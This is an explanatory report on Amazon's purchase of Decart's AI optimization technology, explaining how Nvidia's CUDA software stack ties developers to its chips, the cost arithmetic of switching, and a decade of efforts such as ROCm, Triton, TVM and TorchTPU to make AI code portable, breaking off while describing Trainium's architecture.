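# Amazon's purchase of Decart's technology and Nvidia's software lock-in

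## The purchase, and why AI software is tied to one maker's chips

On 23 November 2026 Amazon announced that it would buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS) from the Israeli startup Decart. DOS is software that makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on several kinds of chip. Decart's three founders will move to Amazon with their researchers and engineers. Amazon did not disclose the price. The figure of about $7.5 billion in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026) comes from a Bloomberg report that cites one person familiar with the matter. Regulators still have to approve the deal.

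Amazon designs an AI chip, Trainium, and rents it out through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most AI developers use Nvidia's chips, together with software that Nvidia has been building around them since 2007. Much of the press therefore took the purchase as a move against that software. Peddie (2026) puts this most plainly in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, writing that the deal "targets Nvidia's developer advantage" and that ease of use matters because Amazon plans to sell Trainium beyond its own data centers. Amazon's stated reasons are narrower. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president responsible for its chips, spoke of getting more out of every chip. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, Amazon expects better performance from its own chips and from inference, the running of a trained model to produce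 answers. Making Trainium faster for its current users would not necessarily persuade other developers to switch to it. Whether the purchase helps with that depends on what keeps developers with Nvidia and how difficult or expensive it would be for them to leave.

### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are named after the video-game chips they descend from. All of these accelerators mostly multiply matrices. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with small element-by-element operations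 in between.

People who build AI models write Python, usually with PyTorch, an open-source library that came out of Facebook's AI laboratory. Several layers of software then turn the Python into instructions for the chip, which hardly any model builders write themselves.

The line of code `y = relu(x @ w)` multiplies the matrix x by the matrix w, then applies `relu`, which replaces every negative number in the result with zero. In this example, both matrices are stored in the memory of an Nvidia GPU.

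PyTorch, the framework, is the top layer. For each operation, it has a list of implementations for different devices, and it selects the one for the device that holds the data. For matrix multiplication on an Nvidia GPU, that implementation calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of linear algebra routines. cuBLAS contains many ready-made kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation of a model on an accelerator. The fastest kernel for a square matrix is seldom the fastest for a long thin one, so cuBLAS chooses by shape, number format and GPU generation. For relu, PyTorch uses its own kernel, which its developers wrote in Nvidia's version of C++ and compiled in advance.

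Nvidia's runtime library then passes both kernels to the driver, the software that controls the hardware, and the driver queues them. The GPU works through the queue, cutting the matrices into tiles and spreading the tiles over its processing units. By then the Python program has usually gone on to the next line.

A compiler is software that translates a model or kernel into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's kernel compiler, nvcc, can turn a kernel's C++ code into PTX, an intermediate code common to all Nvidia GPUs, and the driver can then translate PTX into machine code for the installed GPU. Programs written years ago will therefore often run unchanged on a new Nvidia GPU, which makes it easier to stay with Nvidia. Since 2023 PyTorch has also had a compiler near the top of the stack. Its `torch.compile` command generates new kernels for a whole stretch of the model, rather than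 handling one operation at a time as ordinary PyTorch does.

Much of the gain from compiling a whole stretch comes from kernel fusion, which Deutscher describes as combining several kernels into one that uses less hardware. Fusion helps mostly by reducing reads and writes to memory. Suppose x and w each measure 8,192 by 8,192 in 16-bit numbers, on an imaginary chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second and moves 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory. (Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2023, is close to this.) The multiplication takes 1.1 trillion operations, so 1.1 milliseconds at best. The relu takes only 0.006% as many operations, but a separate relu kernel has to read the whole 134-megabyte result from memory and write it back, which takes 0.09 milliseconds, or 8% of the time of the multiplication. A fused kernel avoids this delay by applying the relu while the numbers are still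 on the chip. A large model has several such small operations in every layer, and the arithmetic units are nearly idle during each one that isn't fused.

If x and w are on a Trainium chip instead, the line of Python needs little or no change, but Amazon has to supply its own version of everything beneath it: the implementation that PyTorch selects, the library, the kernels, the compiler and the driver. Once it has, the line runs, but it may run slowly. To make it fast, someone also has to find a fast kernel for each shape and fuse the operations that should be fused. People have been doing that work for Nvidia's chips for well over a decade.

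### CUDA and its users

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, which includes a language and the libraries and tools built on it. Before it existed, a scientist who wanted to calculate on a GPU had to express the problem as graphics, with the data stored as image textures and the formula written as a program for shading pixels. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, which let programmers write something close to ordinary C. It ran on gaming cards as well as expensive professional ones, so a student with a gaming PC could learn it at home.

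For some years CUDA was mainly a product for scientific computing. Then in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two Nvidia gaming cards, using kernels Krizhevsky had written in CUDA. Nvidia responded to the demand with cuDNN, a library of tuned kernels for neural networks, in 2014, and soon afterwards with NCCL, which moves data between GPUs when a model is spread over many of them. When PyTorch arrived, these libraries were the obvious thing to build on. PyTorch programmers still send data to an Nvidia GPU by giving the device name "cuda", and the PyTorch version for GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, accepts the same name so that existing scripts will run.

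How much of this a developer ever meets depends on the job.

| What binds the user | On Nvidia's chips | Someone who only writes PyTorch | A kernel writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | CUDA C++, PTX | Never sees it | Works in it every day |
| Tuned libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | Uses them unawares, and notices if they are slow or missing | Calls them, or tries to beat them |
| Debugging and profiling tools | Nsight, cuda-gdb | Needs them after a crash or when a run is slow | Cannot work without them |
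| Trained engineers | A large pool, many self-taught | Relies on those who maintain the open-source code | Is one, and would have to retrain |
| Support for new models on the day of release | Usually ready in the common serving programs | Feels its absence at once | Writes the missing kernels |

Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, writes that a firm which builds its AI products on CUDA has its entire codebase tied to Nvidia. That is about right for a firm that writes its own kernels, but too strong for one that writes PyTorch, since most of its code refers to no particular chip except in the word "cuda". However, few real codebases are pure PyTorch. Most import packages that contain hand-written CUDA kernels, the best known being FlashAttention, a fast implementation of the attention step in transformers. One such package can delay a move to another maker's chips until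 somebody finds or writes a replacement. PyTorch users therefore still depend on the CUDA language indirectly, through kernels that other people wrote.

More people would probably miss the libraries than any other part. Su Lian Jye, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Koh that CUDA removes the need to code complex functions from scratch. For example, a company that trains a model on a few thousand GPUs may not have anyone on staff who understands how the chips exchange results after each step, and it does not need to, because NCCL handles this well enough. On another maker's chips, a weak communication library would leave the accelerators waiting for one another, and the company would pay as much for that time as for time spent computing.

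Support for new models on the day of release is a newer reason that users stay with Nvidia. When a laboratory publishes a model whose weights anyone can download, people want to run it the same day in open-source serving programs such as vLLM. A model made of standard parts will run wherever good kernels for those parts exist, but one with a new kind of attention or a new number format needs new kernels. Developers normally write these for Nvidia's GPUs first because most users have them, and most of those users stay with Nvidia partly because its kernels come first. A model's developer can break this cycle by working with a different chipmaker from the start. Koh reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek will develop programming tools with Huawei for Huawei's Ascend chips, but few chipmakers have a partner of that kind.

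### The price of useful arithmetic

Lock-in is the state of a customer for whom leaving a supplier costs more than it saves. What leaving costs is the switching cost, the one-off expense of moving a workload to another chip: rewriting code, testing it, retraining staff, and the time lost meanwhile. What leaving saves depends on the price of the arithmetic that a model needs, and a buyer can work that out as follows:

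**cost of useful arithmetic = hourly price / (peak rate × MFU)**

The peak rate is the number of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet. MFU, or model FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) utilization, is the share of that peak used for arithmetic the model needs. Training a model with N parameters takes roughly 6N operations for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text: 2N to make a prediction and 4N to work out how to correct the parameters. If a model with 70 billion parameters trains at 950 tokens per second per chip, each chip performs about 400 trillion of these operations per second. On a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion, the MFU is 40%. MFU falls when the chip spends time waiting for memory or for other chips. It also falls when engineers repeat arithmetic to save memory, because the model does not strictly need the repeated operations.

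Google's researchers introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM and reported 46% for training it on Google's own TPUs. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43% for training the largest version of Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100s. A company can therefore reach a high MFU without CUDA, at least if it writes the whole software stack for its own chip and models.

An example with invented numbers shows how much MFU affects the cost of computing. Chip A costs $3 an hour and has a peak rate of 1,000 teraflops (a teraflops is a trillion operations a second). At 40% MFU it does 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so a useful exaflop (here meaning 10^18 operations) costs $2.08. Chip B costs $2 an hour and has a peak rate of 700 teraflops. At peak rates, chip B is slightly cheaper, at $0.79 per exaflop against $0.83 for chip A. But if the software for chip B reaches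 only 25% MFU, a useful exaflop costs $3.17, about 50% more than on chip A. If the software reaches 45%, it costs $1.76, or 15% less than on chip A. The two chips cost the same per useful exaflop when chip B reaches about 38% MFU.

The drop from $3.17 to $1.76 came entirely from software, since chip B's silicon and rent stayed the same. Optimization software can be worth billions to a chipmaker because it can produce drops like this, which fits what DeSantis said about the purchase rather well.

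The formula is less useful for some work, such as when a language model writes an answer token by token for a few users. At each step, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory but does very little arithmetic with each, so MFU is low on any chip and memory speed matters more than the peak rate. Buyers of inference are better off measuring the cost per million tokens directly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerators shipped, similarly calls peak rates "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". The formula works well enough for training and for the stage of inference in which a model reads a long prompt.

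### Small buyers and large ones

Suppose moving to chip B costs $2 million, mostly in engineers' time, and gets the buyer to 45% MFU. A buyer who spends $10 million a year on chip A would save about $1.5 million a year and recover the $2 million in about 16 months. A buyer who spends $1 billion a year would save about $153 million a year and recover the $2 million in about 5 days.

A large buyer's port will probably cost more than $2 million, because the buyer has more models to move and runs them on more machines. But it would have to cost $200 million to take as long to pay back as the small buyer's. Most of the work is writing and testing kernels, and writing a kernel costs no more when it will run on a hundred thousand chips.

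The small buyer recovers its switching cost only if the 15% saving lasts sixteen months, and it may not. Makers bring out new chips every year or two, and Nvidia could wipe out chip B's whole advantage by cutting its price from $3 to $2.54 an hour. To get the money back within a year, the buyer would need to spend $13 million annually. A company that spends $1 million would wait 13 years, so it will not switch. Small buyers also usually have no one who could take chip B from 25% to 45%. They use the software as it comes, and at 25% chip B saves them nothing. Lock-in therefore affects small buyers most, and a better compiler or library from the chipmaker is worth more to them than a discount.

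Each month that a port takes is another month at the old price. For the buyer with the $1 billion bill, that means forgoing nearly $13 million in savings, several times the cost of the port itself. Large buyers therefore have a strong reason to care how quickly they can move, even when the cost of moving is trivial to them.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that the AI company Anthropic used one of its own models to write almost all the kernels for a new AMD accelerator, and that work which used to take up to 12 months took about three days. If the cost of the invented $2 million port fell in the same proportion, it would be about $16,000, and the buyer with the $10 million bill would recover it in four days instead of 16 months. This is a reason not to treat the switching cost as fixed. However, the three days covered prompt processing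 for one model, and "up to 12 months" is the top of a range. Anthropic also has engineers who can recognize a good kernel, while the small buyer is assumed to have none.

The largest AI companies' chip choices fit the arithmetic. By Peake's account, Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips and has arranged for up to a million TPUs, and OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts' worth of AMD's accelerators. OpenAI also serves models on chips from Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors. Software did not tie these companies to one supplier. Price was not their only motive for using other chips, since Nvidia could not always deliver as many as they wanted, and Amazon and Google are both large investors in Anthropic.

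### Nvidia's share in 2026

Estimates of Nvidia's position differ because they measure different things. Koh cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of the world market for high-end data-center AI chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts Nvidia's chips at over 60% of total AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. Much of the gap probably comes from chips that never reach the open market. Google and Amazon have long built accelerators largely for their own data centers, and a count of capacity includes these chips, while a count of sales to customers may not.

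The 60% figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI converts every chip into a number of H100s by its peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100s. It says it is least confident in its Trainium estimates. Because the conversion uses peak rates, it also doesn't account for MFU. If Nvidia's chips had exactly 60% of the peak capacity and ran at 40% MFU while all others ran at 25%, they would do 71% of the useful arithmetic. Given what Google achieved with PaLM, 25% is surely too low for TPUs, but it may not be too low for chips with newer software.

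Ownership of AI computing capacity is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the biggest clouds, own most of the world's supply. In a comparison of the four largest owners, Epoch AI found that Google held the most at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Lock-in affects even owners with the means to leave Nvidia, because a cloud company buys many of its accelerators to rent out, and it buys what its tenants ask for. Amazon can run its own models on Trainium, but it still has to stock Nvidia's GPUs for customers whose code depends on CUDA.

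China is the exception to the global figures. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites the market researcher IDC for the first half of 2026. The software ties are no weaker in China, where engineers also learned on CUDA. But the United States has banned the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so buyers who cannot get them will switch to other chips, however much money and work that takes. Koh reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia. So companies can leave CUDA on a very large scale when they must. Amazon, however, has to win over customers who can still buy from Nvidia.

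## Attempts to make AI software portable, 2016 to 2026

Since about 2016, chipmakers, universities and startups have tried to make leaving Nvidia cheaper for such customers. Some of their tools offer code portability, meaning that the same source code runs correctly on several kinds of chip. Customers who leave Nvidia to save money also need performance portability, meaning that the code runs at close to the best speed each chip allows, but fewer tools offer it.

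### One multiplication on two chips

Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers gives the same result on any accelerator, apart from rounding, but the time it takes depends on the order of the work. Each number in the result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. If a chip fetched both from memory again for each of the 67 million results, it would move 2.2 terabytes. At 8 terabytes a second, that would take 0.27 seconds, more than 500 times as long as the arithmetic takes on a chip from 2025.

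Kernels avoid this by computing the result in tiles. To produce a tile m numbers high and n wide, a processing unit loads m rows and n columns, each K numbers long. It performs 2mnK operations and loads 2(m + n)K bytes, which is mn/(m + n) operations per byte. A 256 by 256 tile gives 128 operations per byte, and a 128 by 256 tile gives 85. Larger tiles are better until the unit runs out of registers, its fastest memory. The running totals for a 256 by 256 tile take 256 kilobytes.

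In *HipKittens*, Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025) timed this multiplication on AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200. The two chips have the same memory speed, but AMD's has a higher peak rate, 2,500 trillion operations a second against 2,200 trillion. The best kernels for the B200 assign some groups of threads only to fetch data while others multiply. Hu and colleagues tried this division of labor on AMD's chip but dropped it.

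| Chip | Groups of threads | Tile | Operations per byte | Trillion operations a second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 4 fetch, 8 multiply | 128 × 256 | 85 | 893 | 36% |
| AMD MI355X | 4 fetch, 12 multiply | 192 × 256 | 110 | 1,278 | 51% |
| AMD MI355X | 8 do both | 192 × 256 | 110 | 1,281 | 51% |
| AMD MI355X | 8 do both | 256 × 256 | 128 | 1,610 | 64% |
| Nvidia B200, with Nvidia's CUTLASS library | Some fetch, some multiply | 256 × 256 | 128 | 1,570 | 71% |

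AMD's chip divides its registers equally among all the groups of threads, so groups that only fetch data hold registers they don't need, and the tile has to shrink. On Nvidia's chip, those groups can pass their registers to the groups that multiply. A programmer who copied the Nvidia design to AMD's chip would get a correct program, but it would run at 55% to 79% of the available speed.

The order of the tiles matters too. The MI355X consists of eight smaller chips, each with its own cache, while the B200 has two. In a larger multiplication, Hu and colleagues raised the MI355X's speed from 900 to 1,068 trillion operations a second just by assigning neighboring tiles to units that share a cache. Nvidia's customers face a milder version of this problem with each new generation of chips. According to Hu and colleagues, open-source attention kernels took two years after the H100's release to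 reach the chip's best speed.

### Translating CUDA programs

AMD took the most direct route in 2016, when it released ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. ROCm includes a programming language called HIP that copies CUDA's C++ almost name for name. The CUDA command `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `hipMalloc`, and a tool called hipify makes such replacements automatically. AMD's compiler then produces machine code for AMD's GPUs. PyTorch's developers keep one set of CUDA kernels and convert them to HIP whenever they build the AMD version.

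Hipify can't convert passages written directly in PTX, and it needs an AMD equivalent for every Nvidia library that the program calls. It also keeps the kernel's original design, including tile sizes and data movement chosen for Nvidia's hardware. In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, IBM researchers Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) measured the effect on a small normalization kernel from vLLM. On AMD's MI250, a version they wrote in another language and tuned for the chip was over 20% faster on average than the converted CUDA. For attention, matching the best speed on the MI250 required changing by hand more than 40% of FlashAttention's almost 70,000 lines of code.

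AMD has too few people who can do that kind of work. Hu and colleagues say that a handful of experts write its fastest kernels in assembly language, the chip's raw instructions. Operations that these experts haven't optimized can be very slow. For one step in training a Llama model on the MI355X, AMD's library ran at 30% of the best speed and PyTorch at 24%.

ZLUDA converts finished CUDA programs, so the user doesn't need their source code. It replaces Nvidia's driver library, receives the PTX inside a program and compiles it for another maker's GPU. Andrzej Janik began it in 2020 while working at Intel. Intel lost interest, AMD paid for the work from 2022 until early 2024, and Janik then published the code. Conversion at this level need not be slow. The hardware site Phoronix found that the CUDA version of Blender, a 3D graphics program, sometimes ran faster through ZLUDA than Blender's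 own HIP version did on the same AMD card.

ZLUDA's troubles have been more legal and financial. AMD asked Janik to withdraw the code in August 2024, and he started again from an older version with a backer he did not name. Nvidia's license terms also forbid converting the output of its CUDA tools to run on other makers' chips. In 2025 the project had two full-time developers, very few for keeping up with CUDA.

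### Compiling the whole model

A converted kernel still reflects the choices its author made for Nvidia's hardware. Google and the University of Washington tried to avoid this by starting instead from the model's graph, a record of which operations feed their output to which others.

Google released the XLA compiler in 2017 for its framework TensorFlow. XLA analyzes the whole graph to determine which operations to fuse and how to arrange the data in memory, then generates the instructions for a TPU, a GPU or an ordinary processor. Google's researchers later wrote a second framework, JAX, with XLA in mind, and used JAX and XLA to reach their high MFU on PaLM.

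Tianqi Chen and others at the University of Washington released TVM in 2017 for use with chips from any maker. Its users describe what a kernel computes separately from how it does so, which includes the tile sizes, the order of the loops and where each piece of data is stored. TVM generates many ways to run the kernel, times some on the actual chip and uses the timings to predict which others are worth trying. In 2018 its developers reported that it ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as frameworks with hand-tuned libraries. In 2023 a project built on TVM ran Meta's Llama 2 on an AMD gaming card at 80% of the speed of Nvidia's best gaming card, when many people thought AMD's cards were hardly usable for language models.

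Even so, TVM and similar compilers have not replaced hand-written kernels in production inference engines, according to *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026). One reason may be that a compiler that searches for the best way to carry out a calculation's original steps won't find improvements that change the steps themselves. FlashAttention, for example, is fast because its inventors rearranged the mathematics of attention so that the chip never has to store a very large intermediate matrix.

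PyTorch was an awkward fit for graph compilers because it ordinarily runs one operation at a time without building a graph. In 2020 Google introduced PyTorch/XLA, which delays operations, collects them into a graph and passes that to XLA. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked. They sampled about 60 functions from each of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, taking the 20 most used and a random selection from every level of popularity. They ran the frameworks' own tests for those functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

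On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. Among the 20 most popular functions, 46% failed on the TPU and none failed on the GPU. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. JAX had almost no failures on either chip, and over 90% of its functions ran faster on the TPU. PyTorch's poor results therefore came from software rather than the TPU hardware, because nobody had yet adapted PyTorch to the TPU as well as Google had adapted JAX.

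The failures are better evidence than the slowdowns. Mince and colleagues timed short tests, in which compiling and moving data to the TPU can take far longer than the calculation. Sorting took 6,000 times as long on the TPU, but convolution, the kind of heavy arithmetic that TPUs are built for, took only 1.5 times as long. A training run repeats the same operations for weeks but does most of the compiling only once. The tests also used a 2022 version of PyTorch, from before a major redesign.

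### Triton and PyTorch 2

Philippe Tillet described the Triton language in 2019 while at Harvard, and OpenAI released it for general use in 2021. In CUDA, programmers specify what a single thread does and have to organize how thousands of threads share data. Triton lets them write operations on whole blocks of numbers in Python, such as loading a block, multiplying it by another and storing the result. The compiler decides which thread handles which number and how the data moves through the chip's internal memory. *Xe-Forge* (2026) describes how the compiler finally produces PTX for Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's own instruction code for AMD's.

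Triton became important for portability mainly through PyTorch 2, the 2023 release that introduced `torch.compile`. TorchInductor, the part of `torch.compile` that generates kernels, writes them in Triton. PyTorch's developers did this for speed, and on Nvidia's A100 they reported average speedups of 2.27 times for inference and 1.41 times for training across more than 180 models. The change also meant that a chipmaker with a good Triton compiler could run the kernels PyTorch generates without writing each one. *Xe-Forge* states that any new chip "must be reachable from Triton to be viable".

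The block size stays in the program as a setting, and Ringlein and colleagues showed how much speed depends on it. They wrote one attention kernel of about 1,100 lines in Triton and ran it on Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI250. They let an autotuner, a program that tries many settings and times each one, search for up to 24 hours per chip. With the best settings it found, the kernel ran at 0.78 to 2.3 times the speed of the best hand-written library for each chip.

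Ringlein and colleagues then ran the kernel on Nvidia's chip with the settings tuned for AMD's, and vice versa. It lost at least 20% of its speed, and 93% in the worst case. Some settings didn't run at all. The source code was identical throughout, so the test is a clean measure of the gap between the two kinds of portability.

A day of tuning per chip is acceptable for a research paper, but not for a server that has to answer requests of every length. Only 7 of the 57 Triton kernels in vLLM used autotuning when Ringlein and colleagues counted. Hochgraf and Pai (2025) write in *A Few Fit Most* that autotuning "overfits", meaning that someone has to repeat it whenever the chip or the shape of the input changes. They had more success shipping several versions of a matrix multiplication kernel together. Their programs were as fast as autotuned ones on GPUs that had not been used for tuning.

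IBM's researchers settled on a similar approach for daily use. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning in advance and reducing the results to a few simple rules, such as a block size of 64 for long prompts on Nvidia's GPUs and 16 otherwise. But most of the speed came from redesigning the kernel. The first version reached only 19.7% of the speed of FlashAttention 3 on Nvidia's H100 when serving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The team made the kernel reuse data for several parts of the calculation, split long texts among more processing units and cut the delay in starting each kernel. The final version ran at 98.6% to 105.9% of FlashAttention 3's speed, and vLLM adopted it as the default attention kernel for AMD's GPUs.

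The comparison covered one user at a time with a 500-token prompt, where memory speed matters more than arithmetic. On AMD, the team had no comparable kernel to test against. Triton did much worse when Hu and colleagues tested heavier arithmetic on the newer MI355X a few months after its launch. Their own matrix multiplication kernels were 1.3 to 3 times as fast as Triton's, and their attention kernels were 1.2 to 4.5 times as fast. Triton is therefore a good way to move software to another maker's GPU when memory is the bottleneck and the compiler has had time to mature, but it is less suited to the heaviest arithmetic on a new chip.

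Hu and colleagues' alternative, HipKittens, gives programmers the same tile operations as an earlier Stanford library for Nvidia's GPUs, but implements them differently. It therefore helps programmers reuse their skills more than their code. On AMD's chips, it matched or beat AMD's assembly kernels in most tests.

### Triton on a chip that is not a GPU

All these tests compared one GPU with another, but Trainium is not a GPU. The closest published parallel to Amazon's problem is *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on bringing Triton to the second generation of MTIA, a non-GPU accelerator that Meta designed for its own data centers. A GPU's hardware keeps recently used data in caches and switches between threads when one has to wait, whereas on MTIA, software has to move the data into the chip's local memory and schedule each step. Trainium also has on-chip buffers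 and separate engines that move data into them, according to *Axon* (2026).

Meta's engineers could keep Triton's language but had to write a new compiler from scratch. Of the 16 GPU kernels they then tried, 11 were directly portable and fast enough to use, although some gave wrong numbers at first because programmers had unknowingly relied on GPUs filling unused entries with zeros. Three of the other five needed small changes, and the most complex needed rewriting to suit how MTIA handles data.

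For matrix multiplication, the engineers added commands to Triton that exist only on MTIA, and the resulting kernels reached over 80% of the performance the hardware allows, matching expert-written C++. Kernels that use these commands can't run on a GPU, so Meta used them only for the few operations where speed matters most and kept standard Triton for the rest. By mid-2025, Meta was using Triton for about 60 types of model on MTIA, where it accounted for 47% of the running time outside matrix multiplication.

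Meta had earlier tried a language of its own, KNYFE, for the chip. Code written in it ran as fast as hand-written C++, but only the most experienced experts could get used to it, so Meta replaced it with the language GPU programmers already knew. Most chipmakers still have their own block language, however. *Axon* lists NKI for Trainium, Pallas for TPUs, and cuTile, which Nvidia has added to CUDA.

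Kernels written by AI models still perform unevenly across chips. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code wrote Triton kernels for the same 110 PyTorch operations on six makers' hardware. Most of the kernels were correct on all six, but Claude Code's speedup score was 0.86 on Nvidia's hardware and 0.18 on the lowest-scoring of the others.

### Mojo and MAX

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, and Tim Davis, a former Google colleague, founded the startup Modular in 2022 to replace more of the stack. Their language, Mojo, looks like Python but gives programmers control over threads and memory, as CUDA does. A kernel's author can write the general method once and supply different details for each chip, and the compiler selects the right ones when it builds the program. Modular's inference engine, MAX, uses Mojo kernels instead of Nvidia's libraries. The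 company added support for AMD's data-center GPUs in 2025.

In principle this allows better performance portability than Triton, because the programmer can step in wherever the compiler chooses badly, but someone still has to do this for every chip. When Hu and colleagues measured Mojo's attention kernel on the MI355X in November 2025, it ran at about half the speed of the best kernels. Its threads repeatedly accessed the same section of on-chip memory at once, so they had to wait for one another. This fault is fixable, and the result covers only one kernel on a chip that Modular had just begun to support. Developers must also learn a new language to write kernels for MAX, while Triton users can stay in Python.

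### PyTorch on Google's chips

By 2025 Google had one of the best alternatives to Nvidia's hardware, but it still lacked good support for PyTorch, the framework that most developers use. Google began TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and released it as open source in October 2026. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) acknowledges that the older PyTorch/XLA required users to change their source code, took very long to compile, and did not support PyTorch's normal way of running one operation at a time.

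TorchTPU makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. The user replaces `.to("cuda")` with `.to("tpu")`, and both PyTorch's normal mode and `torch.compile` work. The developers have added about 450 operations and checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, run without further changes.

This is the closest thing to a repeat of Mince and colleagues' test, but it is more lenient because the team that built the software chose popular models, while Mince and colleagues also sampled rarely used functions. Still, almost half of PyTorch's most popular functions failed on a TPU in 2023, and 5,000 popular models could hardly run if that were still true. Getting mainstream PyTorch models to run on TPUs is now a largely solved problem.

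Simpson writes that the one-line change won't give a TPU's peak performance, because developers often choose a model's dimensions, and how to split it among chips, to suit GPUs. With tuning, the results can be very good. Google reports an MFU of up to 52% for training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, according to *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 智东西. That is higher than Meta reported for Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100s, but Llama 3's largest version is about fifty times bigger, and spreading a model over thousands of chips lowers MFU.

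Amazon is taking the same approach. It opened TorchNeuron, its PyTorch software for Trainium, to all developers the same week (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool for its own AI chips*).

### What became of the optimization firms

Several startups tried to make a business of this work by selling customers models that ran faster on whatever chips the customers had. Between 2023 and 2025, AMD and Nvidia bought five of them.

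| Firm | Buyer | What it offered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nod.ai | AMD, October 2023 | SHARK, software for running models on AMD's, Nvidia's and Apple's GPUs | AMD kept the compiler work going as open source |
| Deci | Nvidia, spring 2024 | Automatic search for model designs that suit a given chip, including Intel's and Qualcomm's | Nvidia closed the platform and used the staff's methods for its own models |
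| OctoAI | Nvidia, September 2024 | Tuning with TVM for many makers' chips, later a service for running models | The service closed at the end of October 2024 |
| CentML | Nvidia, June 2025 | A compiler and cloud service for cheaper training and inference | The service closed in July 2025 |
| Brium | AMD, June 2025 | Faster inference, with no widely sold product | The staff joined AMD's compiler projects |

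None of the three firms that Nvidia bought still sells a product for other makers' chips. Deci's sale was the clearest loss for Nvidia's rivals. Months earlier, Deci had released two models tuned for Qualcomm's data-center accelerator. After the sale, its former researchers used a similar search method to shrink Meta's Llama models to fit on a single Nvidia H100.

OctoAI's founders had created TVM, but by 2024 the company earned most of its money by running open models for customers, largely on Nvidia's GPUs. CentML's compiler also mainly targeted Nvidia's GPUs. Neither firm had found many customers who would pay for the freedom to change chips. Their engineers were useful to Nvidia whatever it thought of their old products, so it would be too simple to conclude that Nvidia bought the firms to shut down portable software.

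AMD, by contrast, gains when code moves easily between chip makers, because most of that code is first written for Nvidia's GPUs. Nod.ai's engineers were major contributors to IREE, an open-source compiler that Google had started, and IREE can still produce code for Nvidia's and Apple's GPUs. AMD said that Brium's staff would work on IREE and Triton. TVM also outlived OctoAI, which Nvidia bought, because TVM belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit. Open-source code with a neutral owner survived these purchases much better than commercial services did.

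According to press reports, Nvidia paid about $300 million for Deci, $250 million for OctoAI and over $400 million for CentML. These reported prices total around $1 billion, less than a seventh of what Amazon is reportedly paying for Decart's technology and engineers.

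## Amazon's Trainium and its software, 2020 to 2026

Amazon wants developers to move to Trainium, a chip that works quite differently from a GPU. Amazon's chip designers come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company it bought in 2015. Their first AI chip, Inferentia, could only run models that were already trained. Amazon revealed it in November 2018 and made it generally available a year later, according to The Next Platform's *How AWS Can Undercut Nvidia With Homegrown AI Compute Engines*. In December 2020 Amazon announced Trainium, which can also train models.

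### One multiplication on Trainium

A GPU has many identical processing units, each running thousands of threads. Trainium has a few large cores, eight on the current Trainium3, each with four different engines that work at the same time. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes what each engine does. The tensor engine multiplies matrices. The vector engine handles operations in which each result depends on several inputs, such as adding up a row, and the scalar engine handles those in which each result depends on only one, such as ReLU. The fourth engine, GpSimd, runs general-purpose code for anything that doesn't suit the others.

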